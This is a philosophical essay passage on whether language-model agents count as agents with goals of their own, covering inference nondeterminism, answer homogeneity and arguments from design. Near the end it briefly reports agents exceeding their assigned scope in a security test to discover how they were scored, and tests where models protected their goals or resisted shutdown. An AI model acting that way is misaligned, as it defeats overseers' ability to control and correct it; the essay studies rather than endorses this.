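At a temperature of zero the random number generator isn't used, but the same prompt often still produces different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The responses diverged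 further after that, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times.

The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If you start with 10²⁰, add 0.1 and then subtract 10²⁰, a computer gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If you subtract 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gives 0.1. A model computes each token's score with a huge number of additions, so when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in rounding can change which one scores higher.

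Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between answers to changes in the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. A busy server makes larger batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. Many engineers had blamed the chips' parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that the calculations in question repeat exactly if everything sent to the chip is the same. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test on a smaller model.

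Fixing the seed does not remove this variation, because the seed controls only the generator that picks tokens, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. Different chips and software versions can also alter the arithmetic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). The effect also occurs above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as a shift in the token probabilities before any sampling.

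The 80 answers are closer to evidence that the surroundings fix the model's behaviour than to evidence that they leave it open. The prompt was the same each time, but the surroundings also include other users' requests. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server always produces the same output when given exactly the same set of requests. So the surroundings fix what the model does through details that nobody is watching, as they do for the leaf on the stream.

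### Three boundaries

Whether a language-model agent meets the bare definition depends on what we count as the agent. For now, we assume that the temperature is zero and that the record of the surroundings includes other users' requests.

The narrowest boundary encloses only the weights. They don't change while the model is in use, so they belong to its make-up, like the bent metal strip in the frost switch. The context is then part of the surroundings and fixes every score, so the weights alone fail the bare definition. The weights do change during training, and a record that covered training would have to treat them as a passing state, but the model that answers customers has normally finished training.

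A wider boundary encloses the model and its transcript, which is everything in the context so far. Suppose the customer writes "Yes, go ahead". The agent issues a refund if it has just offered one, and fetches a human if it has just offered to do that. The latest message is the same in both cases, but the agent's internal state is different, as with the toggle that responds to heads in two ways. Someone with a record of the whole session could still work out what the agent will do, because they could reconstruct the transcript, including the model's own contributions, from the customer's messages and the tools' results.

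The widest boundary also includes the program that runs the loop, its tools and any memory it keeps between sessions. Two copies of the support agent might receive the same complaint in identical sessions, but last month one of them saved a note that this customer had reported three broken parcels in a row. One copy now offers a refund and the other asks for a photograph. The surroundings since the start of the session therefore do not fix the agent's response.

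| Do the surroundings fix the behaviour? | Latest input only | Whole session | Everything since installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model and transcript | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole system with memory and tools | No | No | Yes |

The last column is "yes" throughout because every copy of the software starts with the same empty memory, so any later difference between two copies must have come from outside. Newborn rats, by contrast, already differ internally.

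If the model samples at a temperature above zero and the random number generator is inside the boundary, the second and third rows become "no" in every column, unless somebody outside supplies the seed. But randomness inside a system is not a reason to call it an agent. It would be an especially odd reason here, because a developer could then remove the system's agency by changing the temperature from 1 to 0, even though the system would still read the complaint, remember the earlier parcels and ask for a photograph.

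The middle column gives the better reason to say that a language-model agent meets the definition. For most purposes the whole system is the right thing to consider, since that is what a company deploys and what issues the refund. The start of a session is also a natural place to begin the record for explaining what the agent did today. On those choices, an agent with a memory meets the bare definition even at temperature zero. An agent without a memory is a less clear case, because it meets the definition only if the record starts partway through a session or the sampler is inside the agent.

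*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to Abel and colleagues that if agency depends on the chosen frame, it is a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. This objection mostly fails for the choice of boundary, because different boundaries pick out different systems. A file of weights and a running support agent get different verdicts for the same reason that a heart and a person do. The objection is stronger for the choice of starting moment, because the verdict changes while the system stays the same.

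Locating the agent's boundary is a harder problem, because nothing in the software marks one boundary as its own. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests defining an agent partly by stable borders that it sets and maintains itself. A cell builds its membrane, but engineers decide whether the support agent's memory sits on its own server or in a database shared with forty other programs.

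Researchers can rerun a software agent with one memory removed, which they cannot do with an animal. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the context and replaying recorded tool results to reproduce what an agent did. The same method would test the bare definition directly. A researcher could replay the broken-parcel complaint with every outside input unchanged, delete the note about the earlier parcels, and see whether the agent still asks for a photograph.

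### How varied the answers are

Even when a task is open-ended, a language model often gives similar answers each time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas answers from the same model to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

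Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family produced the same one word for word. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, but 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept these measurements but doubt the conclusion drawn from them. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and roughly a length, so they are similar even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three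 times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The metaphors about time are very repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of them from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the uncertainty about which comparison would appear is about 0.9 bits, slightly less than for a coin toss. But nobody knows whether people's metaphors would vary more. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. The researchers abandoned a small pilot with human volunteers because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

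When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, or included an instruction to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise. The prompt is part of the model's surroundings, so this drop is evidence that the output depends on them.

The sameness of the answers is not evidence against agency either, just as it was not for the enslaved woman who went to the fields on 99 mornings out of 100. Every answer began from a blank transcript, so these experiments cannot show whether a different internal state would have changed the answers. Apart from rounding, only the sampler and, between models, the weights could make two answers differ. To find out how much a model's behaviour depends on its internal state, researchers would have to hold a different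 long conversation with each copy before asking them all for a metaphor about time.

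## Whether language-model agents have goals of their own

A support agent with a memory meets the bare definition, but it is less clear whether it meets the strengthened one, which also requires goals of its own. A company chose the agent's purpose, much as a householder sets a thermostat, but training also gave the agent many tendencies that nobody chose individually.

People disagree about language-model agents partly because they look at different things. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two approaches. The architectural approach is to start from clear cases of agents, such as people or cells, and look for the same internal organisation elsewhere. The behavioural approach is to ask, as a field biologist might of a new species, whether what the system does makes sense only if we treat it as an agent.

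### The case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) take the architectural approach in *Transforming Agency*. They test ChatGPT against the conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity, which Barandiaran helped devise. They conclude that it fails individuality and normativity, and partly fails asymmetry.

ChatGPT does not meet the criterion of individuality because it depends on people and machines to keep it running. It is also unclear what the system would be. It might be the text that passes through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the calculation is for.

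On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT, unlike a living thing, runs no risk of falling apart if it fails to act. Engineers chose its loss function, the formula used in training to measure how far an output falls short of a target. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but does not detect them otherwise.

As for asymmetry, the model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and then each piece of output follows from the text so far, which they compare to rolling downhill. But the output joins the text that the model reads next, so the model partly shapes what it responds to, and memory, planning and tools let it do so more. They therefore call its failure on asymmetry only partial.

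They think the output has a purposeful structure, because a model learns from text that people wrote for a purpose. If it writes a cake recipe, the steps lead to a cake. But they think nothing in the model cares whether anyone ends up with one.

Part of this case is out of date, since agents in 2026 can work for hours with tools and a memory. Barandiaran and Almendros compared a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison counts less against agency than it seems to, because he is plainly an agent and the notes are part of how he acts. The point about mistakes is also weaker now. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an agent that reviewed a program it had written and identified four bugs, although nobody had told it to check.

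The argument about risk has held up much better. An agent that runs for hours doesn't build or repair its server, and its files stay intact whether or not it does its job. A company could create something like a risk by giving the agent a budget and switching it off when the money ran out. But the agent's weights and notes would survive, so the company could restart it a year later, which is impossible with a bacterium that has starved to death.

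A system may be able to have its own norms without a metabolism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese explain in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) that engineers have found it hard to build robots that physically produce themselves, so some researchers try to build robots with self-sustaining habits instead. A similar habit is conceivable in software. Suppose a support agent's memory deletes any note that goes unused for a month. One note is a recommendation to ask for photographs of broken parcels. The agent renews the note each time it asks for them, so the habit survives only because the agent keeps acting on it.

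This is at most the beginning of a norm. A chain letter also survives only while people copy it, and it has no goals. The agent would be a more serious candidate for having goals of its own if many of its habits depended on one another and it changed its behaviour when something threatened them.

### Whether mimicking agency is enough

Jaeger (2024) argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so, because algorithms differ from organisms in three ways. Organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm is given its target from outside. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines, but an organism's physical make-up is inseparable from whatever in it resembles a program. Organisms also live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined,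 while algorithms work in a "small world" of well-defined problems.

The first difference is close to what Barandiaran and Almendros say about self-production. The second helps explain why so little is at stake for software, which can lose one machine and continue on another. The third is harder to accept, because a customer who writes that "something isn't right with the parcel" has not posed a well-defined problem. Jaeger could reply that the model only receives tokens and calculates scores, which are well defined. But people can state vague problems in an alphabet of 26 letters, so a limited set of symbols doesn't make a problem well defined.

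Calling a model's behaviour "mimicry" also doesn't settle whether the model is an agent. A machine that mimics a good chess player well enough is playing good chess, but a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. On the behavioural approach agency is like chess, and on the architectural approach it is like digestion. The strengthened definition falls between the two, because it requires more than the right outward behaviour but doesn't require an agent to be alive.

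Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, distinguish "agentic" systems, which give the impression of agency, from "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, as only organisms do so far. They describe a language model's beliefs and goals as interpretations that people place on arithmetic. That description alone is weak evidence that the model has no goals, because one could equally describe a dog's goals as interpretations of ions crossing membranes.

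### Desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controls each resident and plans its days using a text file. The file begins with a short description of the resident's character and goals, and the program adds what the resident observes.

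One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. This resident invited nine others, and three of them invited more, according to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024). Some accepted and changed their plans for the day.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of desire imply that the host wanted a party. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. On another, a thing has whatever desires best explain its behaviour. On a third, probably the most popular, a desire is an internal representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour, as an English sentence in the host's file does. The exceptions are theories that tie desire to conscious experience or to the details of human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't extend their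 claim to a language model alone, because its desires may not be stable enough.

This is a good case that the host has desires in some sense, but it doesn't show that those desires are the host's own. The researchers wrote the goal into the file, much as someone sets the dial on a thermostat. If they had written that the host wanted to prevent a party, the same program would have tried to prevent one. The guests are more interesting because nobody had written the party into their files, and they came to plan on attending it through what happened to them in the simulation.

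Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat this difference as the important one. On their account, every self-directed system starts with goals from a designer, which may be a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature". An agent then forms new goals, which depend on its experience, its abilities and what its surroundings offer. For example, a capuchin monkey that starts out looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open everything it finds.

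In 2024 they judged that language models were not yet agents. The residents of Smallville met the conditions for agency, but only inside a simulation. Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan and run real chemistry experiments, kept no memory between experiments and could not add to its four tools. They suggested combining the two designs and letting the system write new tools for itself. Some current systems keep notes and write their own tools, so by this standard they are at least candidates for agency.

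Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also deny that a single-celled organism acts in the full sense, because its responses seem to depend on its species and not on what it has learned. They exclude bacteria but allow that software could qualify, while Barandiaran and Almendros include bacteria and exclude software.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* scores systems separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, rather than giving a single verdict. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without anyone's help, so a support agent that issues refunds has more of it than one that drafts refunds for a human to approve. Dung gives ChatGPT no autonomy even in a minimal sense, because it waits for a prompt. High autonomy requires learning and the ability to develop goals the designer did not intend.

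That last requirement is close to the strengthened definition, but Dung's dimension of goal-directedness requires much less. Following Dennett, Dung says a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps predict what it does. A chess program qualifies, since we can predict its moves by supposing it is trying to capture the queen.

| | Main requirement | Bacterium | Language-model agent with a memory |
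|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Norms that arise from sustaining itself | Agent | Not an agent |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Beliefs and desires that explain behaviour | Probably lacks them | Has them |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | New goals formed through individual experience | Not an agent | Not yet in 2024, but possible |
| Dung | Five separate dimensions | Minimal on three | Depends on the dimension and the system |

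Dung also discusses an argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain reward. Some of these programs learn what results each action has and how valuable those results are, and use both to choose what to do. Butlin argues that such a program acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and therefore acts for reasons. Dung replies that acting for reasons requires beliefs that belong to the system as a whole, and perhaps the ability to reflect on them. Otherwise the unconscious calculations that guide your arm would count as reasons too.

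Not every agent needs to be able to reflect, since a dog can look for a cat without reflecting. But in writing "given their goals", Butlin assumes that the goals are the agent's own, which is the point in question under the strengthened definition. A programmer usually decides what counts as reward, so the goals may not be the agent's own.

Recent defences of free will in AI also leave open whether a system's goals are its own. In "Can AI Systems Have Free Will?" (2025), List says we should ask whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, not whether its algorithm is deterministic. Frank Martela argued the same year that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will" of this kind. One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores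 each skill it acquires. Voyager works out for itself what to make next, but its overall goal of becoming the best player in the world comes from its instructions. It could have free will in List's and Martela's sense and still be pursuing somebody else's goal.

### The argument from design

The commonest reason for denying that software has its own goals is that people gave it the goals it has. Set out as an argument, this becomes:

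1. Developers and users set the agent's goals.
2. If somebody else set a system's goals, they are not the system's own.
3. So the agent has no goals of its own.

The first premise is true of the task in the prompt, but less clearly true of what a model learns in training. Developers choose the text and the scoring rule, but not every tendency that results. A school that gives prizes for high marks may produce pupils who love chemistry or pupils who love prizes, and it would be odd to say that the school set both goals.

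The second premise has a bigger problem. Animals got their goals from evolution, but a defender of the premise can set that case aside because nobody chose those goals. Dog breeding is harder to dismiss. Shepherds bred collies for generations to round up sheep, and a collie's urge to do so is still its own. A defender could reply that the breeders started with an animal that already had goals. That is true, but then the collie owns its urge because of how the urge fits into the rest of the animal, so it doesn't matter that somebody chose it. Parents also deliberately teach their children to value honesty, and that value is still the children's own.

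Philosophers have invented more extreme cases to test whether manipulated people are responsible for what they do. Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder by a man called Plum. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him as a child to reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between the cases and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them.

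Plum surely acts in every version but the first, whether or not he is responsible for what he does. He makes plans, notices obstacles and prefers some results to others. The first version is doubtful because the neuroscientists are still intervening, not because they gave him his goals.

In Alfred Mele's best-known case, nobody controls the agent after creating him. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows all the laws of a deterministic world and uses them to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Diana chose Ernie's action before he was born, but he grows up like anybody else, and it would be absurd to say he has never had a goal of his own. If he has had one, the second premise is false.

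Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a narrower test that could rescue part of the argument, but it seems too strict. By this test, a marionette has no desires, however lifelike it is, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain everything it does. A language-model agent usually passes. When the support agent asks for a photograph, no developer was thinking about that request. But Ernie would fail if Diana had planned every one of his actions. So would a waiter who brings soup because a customer asked for it, since the explanation includes the customer's wish that he bring soup. The test would also count against enslaved people, who had desires of their own even though they spent much of their lives doing things that somebody else had specifically ordered.

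In another of Mele's cases, history does seem to matter. Ann is a tireless philosopher. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but cares about other things too, until their dean has brainwashers instil Ann's values in her overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann, but Mele thinks she does not do it autonomously. The brainwashers replaced values that Beth already had. A company that trains a new model has no existing values to replace, so its position is more like Diana's. Retraining an old model might be like brainwashing Beth, but only if the model already had values of its own.

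So the argument from design fails. Its conclusion may still be true, because not every designed thing that could have its own goals must have them, and language-model agents may not.

### Agents without a task

If an agent's goals come only from its instructions, it should have nothing to pursue without them. Szeider tested something close to this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, running each model three times with ten cycles per run. The prompt gave the agent no external task and allowed it to do what it wanted. After each cycle, the software restarted the model and gave it its last response as a private note to itself. The agent could save and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but never wrote first.

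In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project and worked on it. In four, it designed experiments on itself. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| O3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

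One of the O3 runs began with ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. By about the third cycle, the agent had proposed adding a "negative" scent to mark bad routes. It then wrote out an algorithm, analysed a simplified version mathematically and wrote a program to test the algorithm. The agent had no means of running this program, in which it found the four bugs.

In one of the Gemini runs, the agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself, and wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so. This explanation is weak evidence of a pull, because the model was trained on human writing, in which people explain themselves this way.

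All six models had the same prompt, so the differences between them must come mostly from their training. Three runs per model are too few to show much more. The agreement among the GPT-5 runs counts for less because that model ran at a temperature of zero, although Grok's three runs, also at zero, all had different outcomes.

The prompt also set a kind of task, since it described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the training data and the models' design rather than genuine self-awareness.

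The experiment shows that training leaves tendencies that shape what an agent does when its instructions are vague. It doesn't show whether an agent pursues its project in more than a superficial sense, because nobody interfered. The operator could have tested this by deleting the notes about ants halfway through, or by suggesting that the agent write poetry instead. A child whose tower is knocked down will probably protest or start again. If the agent likewise returned to the ants, that would be better evidence of a goal than ten undisturbed cycles.

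### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness in numbers. In "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the score in bits is

G = log₂ n + E[log₂ p]

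where p is the probability that the best prediction based on the goal gives to the option the system takes, and E stands for the average. Suppose there are four doors with food behind one. An animal that always picks the right door scores 2 bits. One that picks it 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, scores about 0.64. One that picks at random scores 0.

The frost switch can turn the heater on or off. It always acts as expected if the goal is to keep the room above five degrees, so it scores 1 bit, the highest score possible with two options. The measure therefore detects whether behaviour fits a goal, but not whose goal it is.

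Other studies measure how well language models keep to a goal they were given. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could do the separate parts of a task, then used the results to predict how well each would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. Most of the models did worse than predicted, and urging them to try harder helped only moderately. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

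In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose looking inside the model instead, for patterns that correspond to how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it works without supervision and how long it persists with a goal. Engineers could then turn each one up or down with a slider. Boddy and Joseph report no data, so we don't yet know whether such patterns exist. Even if they do, a slider would not prove that the goals belonged to the engineers, just as coffee changes how long people persist with their work without making the work any less theirs.

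A devoted servant and someone equally devoted to her own cause would both score high on all of these measures. The measures can show that an agent pursues something, which the strengthened definition requires, but not that the goal is its own.

### When agents go beyond their instructions

Disobedience looks like better evidence that an agent has goals of its own. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of agents that had exceeded their assigned scope during a security test. According to METR, the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

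A consultant hired to raise a restaurant's hygiene rating might break into the inspector's office to read the marking scheme. Nobody authorised the break-in, but he is still pursuing the goal the restaurant gave him. An agent can likewise go beyond its instructions by choosing forbidden means to an assigned end. It can also do so by mistake, as a broken thermostat does when it overheats a room.

If the consultant broke into inspectors' offices on every job, we would look for an explanation in him and not in the job. Training rewards a model for high scores, so it could well produce a general tendency to look for whatever decides the score. Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks in which the scoring has nothing to do with the assigned result, and seeing whether the agents still look for what decides the score.

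A goal learned in training can still be an agent's own, just as a rat can learn to want to reach a lever. It matters more whether the agent keeps pursuing the goal when its instructions change. It usually doesn't keep pursuing a task set in a prompt. If a company replaces "approve refunds when there is proof" with "refuse all refunds", its agent normally switches without any sign of conflict. Some trained tendencies are more persistent. A model may refuse to write malicious software however the user phrases the request, and Boddy and Joseph cite tests in which models protected their existing goals or resisted shutdown.

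These tendencies are the best reason to think that a language-model agent has goals of its own, since the strengthened definition allows goals to come from a system's history, but the reason is not very strong. Thermostats also have a history of selection if their manufacturer keeps whichever ones sell best, and few people would say that this gives them their own goals. Trained tendencies have more claim to be goals, because they guide the agent in situations that no engineer considered. But nothing happens to the agent if it fails, unless somebody decides to retrain it. A language-model agent can be much better at pursuing goals than a bacterium, but the bacterium's goals are clearly its own, and it is doubtful whether any of the agent's are. The agent is therefore a borderline case under the strengthened definition for now.

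### Comparing software with slaves

In a 2010 chapter called "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are things people own, and that it would be a mistake to treat them as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. She relied on a version of the argument from design, in which people determine a robot's goals either directly or by deciding how it acquires its intelligence. She did not mean to defend slavery, and has since acknowledged that one can't use the word "slave" without bringing in the history of human slavery.

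Like a Roman slave with a *peculium*, a software support agent can make a deal for its owner without being a legal person. But the two differ in their goals. Enslaved people had purposes before anyone enslaved them, which is why slaveholders needed threats. A developer doesn't need to threaten a model to make it follow instructions, and instead adjusts its weights until it follows them.

Aristotle described the natural slave as someone who could follow reason but had no purposes apart from the master's. This was false of the people he was writing about, but it fits a software support agent fairly well. That fit is a good reason to avoid the comparison, which can suggest that the description was once true of people. It is also a reason not to rely on an owner's claim that a software agent has no will of its own, because slaveholders made the same claim about the people they held. Those people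 showed that the claim was false by running away, bargaining and fighting back, but there is much less evidence about whether software has a will of its own.

Bryson's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on the argument from design. A dog has goals of its own, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. A company could be responsible for its agents in the same way, even if the agents turned out to have some goals of their own.
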